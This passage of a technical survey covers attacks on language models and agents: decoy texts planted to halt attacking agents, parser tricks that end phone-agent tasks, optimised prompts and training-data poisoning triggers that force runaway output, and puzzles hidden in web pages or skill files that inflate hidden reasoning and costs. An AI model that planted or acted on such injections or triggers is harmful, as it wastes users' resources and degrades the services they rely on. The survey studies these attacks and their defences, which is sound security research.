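The July experiment compared an account with no decoy to one with a decoy containing alarming text, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the text. An ordinary decoy might also slow an agent down by giving it something worthless to investigate, or make it suspicious. Cox reports that agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. A third set of runs, using a decoy secret that contained an ordinary fake password, would have separated the effect of the text from that of the decoy itself.

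Tracebit's next study, *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), fills part of this gap. It covers 773 runs with seven models, and its baseline account contained ordinary canaries. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of the 71 baseline runs. The models and the list of objectives had changed since July, but this figure would be much lower if ordinary canaries stopped agents, so the decoy text probably caused most of the July result.

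The October study is not a replication, though, because Tracebit widened the term "context bomb" to include other traps, such as false leads and slow services. It also excluded every run that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, the outcomes that the July texts were meant to produce.

Some agents still stopped early, for a different reason. One trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs but in only 2 of 40 with the report in place. Some of them accepted its warnings and left alone targets they could have exploited. Xiao's false notice had a similar effect on agents with legitimate work.

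With all nine traps in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight of its ten runs, and Opus succeeded in three. Tracebit concludes that more capable models are harder to deceive. In July, however, the strongest attackers had lost the most, presumably because alarming text works by triggering a filter and does not depend on fooling the model.

Nobody outside Tracebit appears to have repeated either experiment. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports the July figures without a new test. Tracebit has an interest in a good result because it has since built the technique into a product, but it has also published the texts, so others could check them.

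The choice of models also limits the result. The July study included no OpenAI models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused to carry out any simulated attacks. Opus was included because Anthropic had granted the researchers an exception for security work. Its 93% success rate without a decoy was therefore measured under that exception, and an ordinary customer attempting the same attack might have encountered other safeguards first. Opus also ran in a different harness from the other four models, which may explain some of the difference between its results and theirs.

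### How attackers could adapt

According to Pasquini and colleagues, three groups had already published work in late 2024 on planting injections to expose or disrupt attacking agents, though reports sometimes present this technique as new. Developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions. Text that triggers a refusal gets around some of this training because it works even if the model does not obey it, but attackers can respond in other ways.

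The easiest workaround for an attacker whose agent keeps refusing is to delete the tool reply that contains the decoy text and resume, just as a developer could after encountering Anthropic's test string. A reader of Schneier's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) predicted that attackers would notice the halts, read their logs and add filters. A filter for known strings would be easy to write now that the strings are public, but encoding the text makes it harder to filter. In early tests, models that decoded the text on their own still stopped about 90% of the time.

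Attackers can also use a model without safety training. Schneier expects more of them to do so as more people run models on their own computers. Tracebit has not tested how well these models hack or how they respond to the decoy texts.

Another option is to teach the agent to recognise traps. Pasquini and colleagues describe a hacking agent that identified 97% of common decoy systems after its prompt listed the signs, compared with 19% before. But an agent that avoids every doubtful secret will also miss some real ones, and the false report in the October study exploited this kind of caution.

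### The defender's own agents

A model refuses because of what it reads, regardless of whom it is working for. A company's own maintenance agent would also stop if it opened the decoy, and an AI system investigating the alert might open it to see what the intruder had found. Tracebit chose its texts for their ability to interrupt routine maintenance, so they are very likely to interrupt it in a customer's account.

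Tracebit suggests choosing a text that affects other providers' models but not the defender's own. This protects the defender's agents but won't stop an attacker who uses the same model, which is a serious gap if both prefer the best one available. Tracebit also points out that an intruder is more likely to list and read every secret, while a maintenance agent usually fetches only the one it needs.

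Even if a company's own agents rarely read the decoy, they could trigger it more often than attackers do. If the agents run 2,000 jobs a day and one job in a thousand reads the decoy, two jobs will halt every day, each with a false alarm. Most companies presumably face far fewer AI intruders than that. A defender could reduce the problem by denying its own agents permission to read the decoy, but then the decoy wouldn't stop an intruder who took over one of those agents.

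### A parser that misread the screen

An ordinary programming error can also halt an agent, without any refusal. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, tested agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. The model writes its next action as text, such as a "type" command followed by the words to enter. The harness has a parser that turns this text into taps and keystrokes. The parser searches the text for known commands, including one that ends the task.

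The attack used a captcha whose answer was the agent's stop word. The model solved the captcha and wrote a command to type the answer. The parser then found the stop word, treated it as the stop command and ended the task. In a related attack, an app's name contained the punctuation that the agent AutoDroid used to separate list entries. AutoDroid could not recognise any of the apps listed after that one, and reported that it could not find the app the user wanted.

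These attacks always worked on AppAgent and MobileAgent, with or without long-term memory. They worked half the time on agents that relied on a text description of the screen. The attacker had to know the stop word or the punctuation, but could find it by guessing. MobileAgent-v2 was immune because its parser looked for the stop command only after checking for all the others.

The captcha in AgentDojo was meant to distract the model from its task, whereas this one worked because the model did what it should. Neither more safety training nor a better prompt would have helped. Yang and colleagues recommend either checking for the stop command last or writing a stricter parser that separates a command from its accompanying text. Harnesses that receive each tool call's command and text in separate fields should avoid the error, provided no later step searches the text for commands. Since the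 stop command normally means the agent has finished, a harness with this fault may also report the interrupted task as complete.

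## Text that keeps a model writing up to its length limit

The captcha in the phone experiments ended a task too early. Other text instead keeps a model writing until it reaches its output cap. This happens only if the model produces something other than the end-of-sequence token at every step before the cap.

### The chance of stopping

If a model ended its response with the same probability $p$ at every step, its responses would average $1/p$ tokens. The chance that it is still writing after $N$ tokens would be

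$$P(L>N)=(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

With $p$ at 1 in 500, only about one response in 3,600 would reach a cap of 4,096 tokens. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, about two thirds would. So in this simple model, an attacker can make most responses reach the cap by making the end token twenty times less likely, without ruling it out entirely.

A real model's chance of stopping is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high once the answer is complete. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides figures that show how far a real model departs from a constant $p$. Replies from Llama 2's 7B chat model, released in 2023, averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. With a constant stopping chance, the longest would have had roughly 575 tokens, and the odds against all 50 staying within 178 would have been more than a million to one.

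If the stopping chance at step $t$ is $h_t$, the chance of passing $N$ tokens is the product of all the chances of continuing:

$$P(L>N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-h_t)$$

A single step with a high $h_t$ is usually enough to end the response, so the attacker has to keep $h_t$ low at every step. The attacker can do this either by setting a task with no natural end or by getting the model to write text in which nothing resembles an ending.

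Simply asking for a long response did not work well in 2024. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 125 requests to repeat a word, count, continue a recursive pattern, or write long articles or programs, with target lengths of up to 16,000. The models refused or stopped early, and their replies averaged less than 2,000 tokens.

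Gao and colleagues suggest that a model rarely writes more than the longest response in its fine-tuning examples. They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which was a long repetition. The longer they made that example, the longer the model's replies to repetition requests became. But its replies to the other four kinds of request did not change, so there is probably no single limit, and models seem to learn how long the reply to each kind of request should be.

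### Why repetition feeds itself

A model that has begun to repeat itself tends to continue. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely the model is to write it again. The effect was strongest for sentences that were already probable, such as those from Wikipedia and books, which came close to their maximum probability after only a few copies. This evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers varied the number of copies in the context and measured how the model's predictions changed.

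Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence. If the chance of another copy stays at 90%, the loop lasts about ten copies, or 100 tokens. If it climbs to 99.9%, the loop lasts about 1,000 copies, or 10,000 tokens. A higher chance of repetition also leaves less probability for the end token. If the first token of the next copy has a probability of 99.9%, the end token can have at most 0.1%.

Attention heads called induction heads are part of the cause, because they continue earlier patterns in the text. If "office" followed "Lisbon" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "office" more likely after the next "Lisbon". This helps a model keep names and code consistent, but in a loop each repetition gives the head another place to copy from.

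Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption cites research on "repetition neurons". Those in the middle layers detect a repeated pattern, and those in higher layers strengthen the copying. A layer-by-layer causal analysis suggests that these neurons often act on signals from induction heads. Another study in the survey treats repetition as a fallback for when the model has no confident continuation. This fallback might start some loops, which the copying then sustains.

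Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for the causes of repetition inside three small open models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. To choose which layers to examine, they wrote eight prompts that invited repetition, such as a sentence that ends with the same name several times. They calculated how much each layer added to the repeated word's score compared with an alternative, and found that the middle and final layers added the most. This result is only correlational, because they did not change any layer to test its effect.

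They did intervene on the features. They turned each one up in turn and kept those that pushed a repetition score to 0.4 or more. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the share of words that occur more than once. They then turned whole groups of these features up or down, with randomly chosen features as a control. These are the scores on questions that ask for lists:

| Model | Unchanged | Random features turned up | Repetition features turned up | Repetition features turned down |
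|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (layer 9) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 22) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (layer 24) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Repetition rose when these features were turned up partly because Yao and colleagues had selected them for that effect. The drop in repetition when they were turned down is better evidence that the features contribute to ordinary repetition. This drop was large in two models and small in Gemma. Turning the features down hardly changed the scores on simple factual questions, where there was little repetition to remove.

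Many of the features concerned names, times or mathematics, but this is another correlation. The main tests measured repetition rather than length, so they do not show that a model without these features would stop sooner.

### Optimised strings

Geiping and colleagues used an optimiser to write a 64-token string for the user's message to Llama 2. The optimiser needs the model's weights. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens, tries several hundred versions of the string and keeps the best. They optimised the string to make the model likely to start its reply with a short greeting repeated 24 times, which worked better than aiming to suppress the end token.

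With the string, replies averaged 6,019 tokens instead of 128, an amplification factor of 47. Once the model had left the normal chat format, it produced long stretches of gibberish rather than just repeating the greeting. Replies averaged 14,613 tokens when the software always picked the most probable token instead of sampling at random, probably because random sampling sometimes picks an end token even when it is improbable. The optimiser also found 16-token strings with the opposite effect, which made the model end its reply immediately.

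In December 2024, Dong and colleagues published Engorgio, an attack that directly targets the end token. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) describes it as a method that uses a model's weights to learn prompts that suppress the token. It made outputs 2 to 13 times as long, and some of the prompts also worked on other models. As in Geiping and colleagues' test, the attack text was the user's prompt.

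In December 2025, a benchmark tested attackers who can't see the weights. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, assume that the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies, but knows how the model divides text into tokens. They define the over-generation factor as

$$\mathrm{OGF}=\frac{L}{C}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $C$ is the size of the model's context window. A response is a stall if it reaches the cap without an end token, and the stall rate is the share of responses that do this. They also propose measuring how long a response continues after its last new run of eight tokens, which separates a loop from a response that is merely long.

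Their first attack, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven English words. It starts with 20 prompts, keeps the half that produce the best results, recombines them and changes some words at random. Each prompt earns a reward of

$$R=L-2\ell-5\,(B-i)$$

where $\ell$ is the prompt's length, $B$ is the cap and $i$ is the position of the end token. The last term drops out if the model never emits one. An early ending therefore costs much more than a slightly longer prompt.

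EOGen was clearly effective on only one of three models. On Phi-3-mini, its prompts gave an average over-generation factor of 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random short prompts and 0.96 for a plain request to babble forever. On Llama-2-7B the figure was 0.47, barely above the 0.42 for random words. On DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Manu and colleagues report 0.49 for EOGen and 0.50 for random words, which contradicts their claim that EOGen beat every baseline on all three models.

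The second attack, RL-GOAL, trains a small network by reinforcement learning to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. It was trained only against Llama-2-7B and then tried on other models, with a cap of 16,384 tokens:

| Model | Average tokens without prefix | With prefix | Amplification factor | OGF with prefix | Stall rate with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 | 2.04 | 28.7% |
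| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 2.70 | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 | 1.52 | 0.3% |

Manu and colleagues call Llama-2-13B-chat comparatively robust. It never stalled, and its over-generation factor was a quarter of Llama-2-7B's. But the attack multiplied the length of both models' replies by the same amplification factor, 5.6. The 13B model had been trained to chat and normally gives short answers, whereas the 7B model was a base model, which continues text and often runs on without any attack. A developer who pays by the token would care about the amplification factor as well as the total length.

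The over-generation factor is also poorly suited to current commercial systems. It can exceed 1 only if the software lets a model write past its context window, as it did in these tests. For a model with a window of a million tokens, a runaway response of 16,384 tokens would score 0.016. The stall rate does not have this problem, although it depends on the operator's cap.

### Ordinary requests

*BenchOverflow*, published in January 2026, uses nine kinds of plain request, with no strange strings. Some ask for a set length, such as 1,200 trivia questions, and others ask for the full text of an old book, an endless poem or every step of a huge calculation. One kind, called tokenizer stress, asks for content that uses many tokens, such as the numbers up to 10,000 written out in words.

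Feiglin and colleagues sent 100 prompts of each kind to nine models, four times each, with a cap of 5,000 tokens. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Sonnet model. For comparison, they used 100 everyday prompts from a public collection of conversations. Their main measure, the cap-saturation rate, is the share of responses longer than $N$ tokens, where $N$ is 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000. This is a direct estimate of $P(L>N)$.

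All nine models wrote much longer responses to these prompts than to everyday ones. Responses reached the length limit most often when prompts demanded a set length or stressed the tokenizer. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that explicit requests for length mostly failed. The two studies used different prompts, so comparing them does not prove that newer models comply more readily, but developers have worked to make models capable of longer answers.

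Refusals did not reliably prevent long responses. When asked to list everything in a vast category, GPT-5 refused 73% of the time and the Claude model 88%, usually briefly. When asked for the text of an old book, GPT-5 refused 5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for Claude. Some responses that counted as refusals still came close to the length limit, because the model apologised that the full task was too long, offered a short version and then wrote several thousand tokens.

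It is debatable whether most of this is runaway generation. A model that writes 1,200 trivia questions on request is doing what the user asked, even if the provider would rather it didn't. The comparison with everyday prompts also doesn't give an amplification factor, which would require running the same task with and without the added text. The benchmark does show that a request can make a model fill its output cap without gibberish or special access, which is useful to an attacker who can get such a request into a page.

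### If the text came from a web page

In all four studies, the text that triggered long outputs came from the user. The 2023 tests on Bing Chat did put a looping task in a web page, but they recorded timeouts, not token counts. So there is much less evidence about planted text than the list of attacks suggests.

The closest available evidence is a second test of EOGen, in which Manu and colleagues added the evolved words to the end of a normal instruction. The over-generation factor fell from 1.39 to 0.74 on Phi-3-mini but rose slightly on the other two models. On all three, it was about 2.5 to 2.7 times the figure for normal instructions alone, so the words kept some of their effect next to a real task. An attack through a retrieved page would be harder, because the words would sit among thousands of other tokens and under a label that marks them as a tool's output.

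A plain request for 1,200 trivia questions faces a different obstacle, because the assistant first has to accept it as part of its task. Suppose it does so in a share $s$ of cases, and that the response is then $A$ times as long as usual. The average amplification factor is

$$1+s(A-1)$$

With $s$ at 5% and $A$ at 40, this comes to 2.95. An injection that fails 19 times out of 20 could still nearly triple the average resources used to handle that page. Most users would not notice the problem, because they would see a normal answer.

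### Triggers installed in training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can poison it with a trigger, a phrase that makes the model write up to its length limit whenever the phrase appears in the context. The phrase doesn't have to be an instruction, so a prompt injection detector may miss it. The trigger has no effect on a model that hasn't been poisoned, so results from studies of these triggers should not be read as results on ordinary models.

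Gao and colleagues call their version P-DoS. For less than a dollar, they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service on nine normal examples and one very long repetition. When asked to repeat something, the model then produced 16,384 tokens, its maximum at the time, regardless of how many repetitions were requested. After fine-tuning on ten normal examples instead, it produced 489. The quality and length of its other answers barely changed, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault.

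With open models, they could also change the training method and use a hidden trigger phrase. These experiments give the most direct evidence about the end token. Removing the token from the poisoned examples had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B, whose replies to the trigger still averaged about 135 tokens. Removing it and making the examples repetitive raised the average to 4,485. The strongest version added a penalty for the end token at every position:

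$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log P_i(\text{end token})$$

Here $K$ is the number of tokens in the response. Training lowers the formula's value, and with it the chance of stopping at each step. After training, the replies always reached the cap of 16,384 tokens. Gao and colleagues also trained coding agents to write a program with an endless loop when they met the trigger. Such a program occupies the computer that runs it even if the model's output is short.

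P-DoS needs access to the fine-tuning stage, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, placed their trigger in the much larger body of web text used for pre-training. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including fake conversations in which random characters followed the trigger. The trigger still worked after the models had standard training to be helpful and safe, and in the most effective case it turned every reply into gibberish. Poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough for a clear effect.

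The output was gibberish but not unusually long, so this attack denies the user an answer without necessarily increasing the bill. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could put such a trigger in their web pages to stop RAG systems from using the pages. Aphyr did much the same with Anthropic's test string, which needed no poisoning because Anthropic had built in the response.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents as training sets grow. Measuring the poison as a percentage of the training data is therefore misleading, because it makes the attack look harder on larger sets. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half got an amount of text suited to their size, and the rest, all from the two smallest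 sizes, got half or double that amount. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The thresholds in the two studies roughly agree when measured in tokens. In the 2024 study, 0.001% was about a million tokens, and a tenth of that was not clearly enough. In the 2025 study, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and 100 would have contained about 168,000. The threshold for this simple behaviour may therefore be a few hundred thousand tokens, which one person could publish on a website.

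Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker would also have to get the documents past developers' training-data filters, and random characters are easier to filter out than normal prose. Neither study installed a trigger for very long output during pre-training. This may be possible, but P-DoS has shown it only in fine-tuning.

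### Output caps and repetition penalties

An output cap limits runaway text whatever its cause, even an unknown trigger. The largest possible amplification factor is the cap divided by the normal reply length. If replies normally run to 500 tokens, the factor is at most about 8 with a cap of 4,096 tokens and about 33 with a cap of 16,384. Gao and colleagues note that OpenAI's caps grew from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16,384 for GPT-4o. Higher caps allow longer work, but they also let a runaway response use more tokens.

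A low cap cuts off long work. A 6,000-token translation loses almost a third of its text at 4,096 tokens, and a data file cut at that point may be unreadable. Setting a separate cap for each task avoids much of this. A button that summarises emails rarely needs more than a few hundred tokens, so the developer can set a low limit there and a high one for a tool that drafts reports.

Some programs respond to a cut-off by automatically asking the model to continue. This rescues the translation, but it can also restart the attack. The new request contains all the text so far, and if that text is a loop, its many copies make another one likely. A program could check for repetition before it continues. (A cap on each response also does little against an agent that makes hundreds of short tool calls.)

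Repetition penalties act earlier, by making tokens less likely once the model has used them. In one common form, the software lowers the score $z_v$ of a token $v$ according to the number of times $c_v$ it has already appeared:

$$z'_v=z_v-\alpha c_v$$

Suppose the next token in a loop has odds of 999 to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, ten earlier uses cut the odds to about 7 to 1, and after twenty the token is unlikely to appear again. The loop breaks unless repetition raises the token's odds faster than the penalty lowers them.

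A repetition penalty strong enough to break every loop may also make a model vary text that should stay the same, such as the separators in a table, the brackets and keywords in a program, or the name of a party in a contract. The penalty has little effect on output that is long but varied, such as 1,200 different trivia questions.

Changing how the software samples tokens also has mixed results. In Yao and colleagues' tests, sampling from a short list of likely tokens instead of always taking the most probable one cut GPT-2's repetition score on list questions from 0.36 to 0.13. But the text became much less predictable, with perplexity rising from 8.7 to 30.5. On academic questions, the same change increased Llama-3.1-8B's repetition score from 0.21 to 0.36.

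Another defence in Zhang and colleagues' survey makes the end token more likely, reversing what the attacker does. This could cut long answers short. Under the stopping-probability model, adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping at every step would end about 39% of 5,000-token reports early. To avoid this, the software would have to raise the chance only when something looked wrong.

Feiglin and colleagues tried simply adding a reminder to be concise. It shortened responses to most of their long-output prompts but worked less well against tokenizer stress. They also measured its effect on everyday questions, using a language model to judge the answers:

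| Model | Average tokens | With reminder | Full answers | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8% | 45.5% |

Most of the lost full answers became partial ones. For Gemini and Qwen, that is still a large loss to accept on every question for protection against a rare attack. GPT-5 lost no full answers but also had the smallest token savings. Its token count probably includes hidden reasoning, which a request for a concise answer may not shorten much.

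## Planted puzzles that lengthen a model's hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before it writes a one-line answer, and the user usually sees only the answer. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, first version February 2025) showed that an attacker can lengthen this hidden reasoning by planting a puzzle in a web page, document or code repository. The model works through the puzzle and then answers the user's question correctly. The user notices at most a delay, and whoever pays for the tokens gets a bigger bill.

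In one test, the model was asked what year the first human landed on Mars. With a clean encyclopedia article as its source, it used 384 reasoning tokens and replied that nobody had landed there yet. It gave the same reply after 10,624 reasoning tokens when the article contained a puzzle.

### The attacker's objective

Let $q$ be the user's question and $z$ the outside text that the harness supplies with it. The model produces some reasoning and an answer $y$, and $R(q,z)$ is the number of reasoning tokens. This number varies from run to run, so the attacker cares about its average. The attacker looks for the altered text

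$$z^*=\arg\max_{\tilde z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(q,\tilde z)\;\big|\;\tilde y\approx y\big]$$

where $\tilde y$ is the answer the model gives with the altered text $\tilde z$. In words, the attacker wants the version of the source that makes the model reason longest while leaving the answer about the same. The runaway text in the previous section is easy to notice because it fills the screen. Here a wrong or strange answer would count against the attacker, since it might lead the user to inspect the source.

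The attacker can edit the source and send questions to the target model, or to a similar one, but cannot see the target's weights. The idea comes from older attacks that feed a program the inputs it handles most slowly. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of such attacks on neural networks, notes that reasoning models give attackers many more kinds of work to trigger.

### Why Sudoku costs more than an olympiad problem

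Kumar and colleagues first measured how many reasoning tokens different puzzles take. They used o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025:

| Puzzle | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (visual patterns) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
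| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (trick questions) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum problems | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

A Sudoku took more than twice as many tokens as an olympiad problem, although almost anyone would find the Sudoku easier. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps reasoning when it can check its own steps. A wrong digit in a Sudoku eventually produces a contradiction, and the model goes back and tries another. If a model needs 40 tokens to fill and check a cell, and does this ten times for each of 50 empty cells, it uses 20,000 tokens. On a problem where it cannot check whether an idea is working, it has less to go back and correct.

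They did not test this explanation, but a later study supports part of it. In *SMTrap*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) classified the steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning on 200 Sudokus and 200 zebra puzzles, in which clues reveal who lives in which house. The steps of proposing a value, checking it, hitting a contradiction and revising made up 85.2% of the reasoning on Sudokus and 96% on zebra puzzles.

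They also kept the puzzles the same size, varied only the clues, and counted how often an ordinary constraint-solving program ran into a contradiction on each version. Versions with more contradictions generally led to longer responses from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the increase was not perfectly steady. This is better evidence than comparing Sudokus with olympiad problems, which differ in many other ways. An attacker can also use the contradiction count to find puzzles that lengthen responses, without paying to query a model. A desktop computer produced one in tens of seconds, and the resulting puzzles kept GPT-5.5 running for dozens of minutes on OpenAI's website. The user submitted the puzzle in these tests, so they don't show whether a model would try to solve one it found on a web page.

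For most of their attacks, Kumar and colleagues chose the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of something that moves between states and collects rewards. The planted text lists several invented sequences of states and rewards and asks for the value of each state. The model has to add up the rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ that follow each visit,

$$G=r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and then average the results. None of the arithmetic is hard, but there is a lot of it. Adding more does not always help the attacker. When one version asked for several methods of calculation, the model remarked that the work would be extremely lengthy, assumed that the results agreed and moved on.

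### Improving the puzzle and hiding it

Two puzzles of the same kind can differ greatly in cost, so the attack includes a search for expensive ones. A language model receives a few existing puzzles with their scores and writes new variants. The attacker runs each variant $n$ times and scores it by

$$Q(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log R_i(d)$$

where $R_i(d)$ is the number of reasoning tokens that puzzle $d$ took on run $i$. The logarithm keeps one freak result from dominating. Suppose one puzzle takes 2,000 tokens on three runs and 40,000 on a fourth, and another takes 8,000 every time. The first has the higher plain average (11,500), but the second has the higher score, and it is the more reliable choice.

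The attacker also has to keep the puzzle out of the answer. If the planted text only tells the model to solve the puzzle and not mention it, the model tends to skip the puzzle because the solution has no use. The planted text therefore gives the solution a small, harmless use, such as deciding which extra word to put in the answer. With some wordings, the model called the task inappropriate and answered from the article alone.

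The attack can therefore slightly alter the answer. One reply about Mars contained the phrase "in a fun twist, true". Kumar and colleagues scored answers on whether they stayed on the user's question, and a stray word like this did not lower the score, so their near-perfect scores slightly overstate how well hidden the attack is.

An attacker can paste one general text into many sources or weave the puzzle into a particular article. In a woven version for the Mars question, the puzzle's solution selects one of two sentences, both of which say that nobody has landed there. Weaving the puzzle in takes more work, but a defender who cuts it out may lose information needed for the answer.

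### Results by dataset

Kumar and colleagues tested the general version on nine models with three datasets. FreshQA asks factual questions and supplies long Wikipedia pages. SQuAD does the same with short passages, averaging about 118 tokens. MuSR contains invented stories, and the model has to name a murderer, work out where someone would look for an object, or assign people to a team. The table shows how many times as many reasoning tokens each model used with the puzzle in place:

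| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR (highest of three tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13 | 46 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 13 | 39 | 6 |
| Grok | 11 | 27 | 11 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 36 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 20 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 4 | 35 | 8 |
| Mistral | 3 | 13 | 5 |

SQuAD looks by far the most vulnerable, but this is mostly an effect of division. With the puzzle in place, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every dataset. Without it, o1 needed 570 on FreshQA, 160 on SQuAD and 720 to 1,300 on MuSR. If a question normally takes $R$ tokens and the puzzle adds $D$, the amplification factor is

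$$A=\frac{R+D}{R}=1+\frac{D}{R}$$

With $D$ at 7,000, the factor is about 45 for a question that normally takes 160 tokens and about 7 for one that takes 1,200, even though the number of extra tokens is the same. DeepSeek-R1's figures on MuSR are low for a different reason. It used only 600 to 710 tokens there, so it must have largely skipped the puzzle.

Tuning the puzzle made the attack stronger. On 50 FreshQA questions, GPT-5's factor was 6.4 with the general text and 21.2 after the search improved that text. It was 24.2 with a woven puzzle and 27.7 after the search improved that puzzle.

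Accuracy mostly changed by a few points in either direction. Some drops were larger, such as Claude 3.7's from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries and Grok's from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. The attack usually lengthens the reasoning without making the answer wrong, but sometimes it does both.

### Images and coding agents

For images, Kumar and colleagues added visual clutter. They asked general questions about everyday objects and compared 15 plain pictures with 15 that had unusual art styles, labels, unrelated comparisons or facts in Swahili. The cluttered pictures made reasoning 2.7 times as long on Kimi K2.6, 2.2 times on GPT-5 and 1.5 times on Claude Sonnet 5. Visible answers also grew, by 79% on Kimi. It is debatable how much of this is an attack, because a model asked what to know about apples has more to discuss if the picture is an annotated chart.

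For coding agents, they planted a puzzle in a README file, in source code or in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Solving the puzzle decided a minor detail of the finished program, such as a colour or shape. All the programs passed their tests. Skill files had the largest effect:

| Agent | Reasoning tokens, clean | With poisoned skill file | Factor | Output tokens, clean | With poisoned skill file |
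|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 | 182 | 389 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 795 | 4.3 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 622 | 2.8 | 2,495 | 10,545 |

The highest factor is 12.7, for OpenCode with a poisoned skill file. The paper's abstract gives 17 for coding agents, but none of the paper's reported averages is that high, and its introduction and conclusion both give 12.7.

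Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is more robust than the other two agents, but this is true of its reasoning and not its cost. Its output tokens quadrupled, because agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the puzzle instead of reasoning it out. The poisoned skill file added roughly 7,000 to 9,000 reasoning and output tokens per task on all three agents. A developer who monitored only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the increase on two of them.

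### What one question costs

Providers charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the model used as many tokens as o1 did on an average FreshQA question, the cost would be:

| | Clean source | Source with puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 7,270 tokens, 5.8 cents | 7,600 tokens, 6.1 cents |
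| Reasoning and answer | 640 tokens, 2.6 cents | 7,220 tokens, 28.9 cents |
| Total | 8.4 cents | 35.0 cents |

The model does 13 times as much reasoning, but the total cost is only 4.2 times as high because the developer was already paying for a long web page as input. With SQuAD's short passages, the cost rises 34-fold, from just under 1 cent to 30 cents. A service that answered 10,000 FreshQA questions a day from poisoned pages would pay about $2,700 more per day.

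A newer model's token counts would differ. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, which would bring the total to about 22 cents. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listing, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, every amount in the table would be a quarter higher and the ratio would stay the same. GPT-6 Astra can produce up to 128,000 output tokens per response, so the output of one response could cost at most $6.40.

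The user also waits longer. At 100 tokens per second, o1's extra reasoning on a FreshQA question would take a little over a minute.

### Do newer models resist better?

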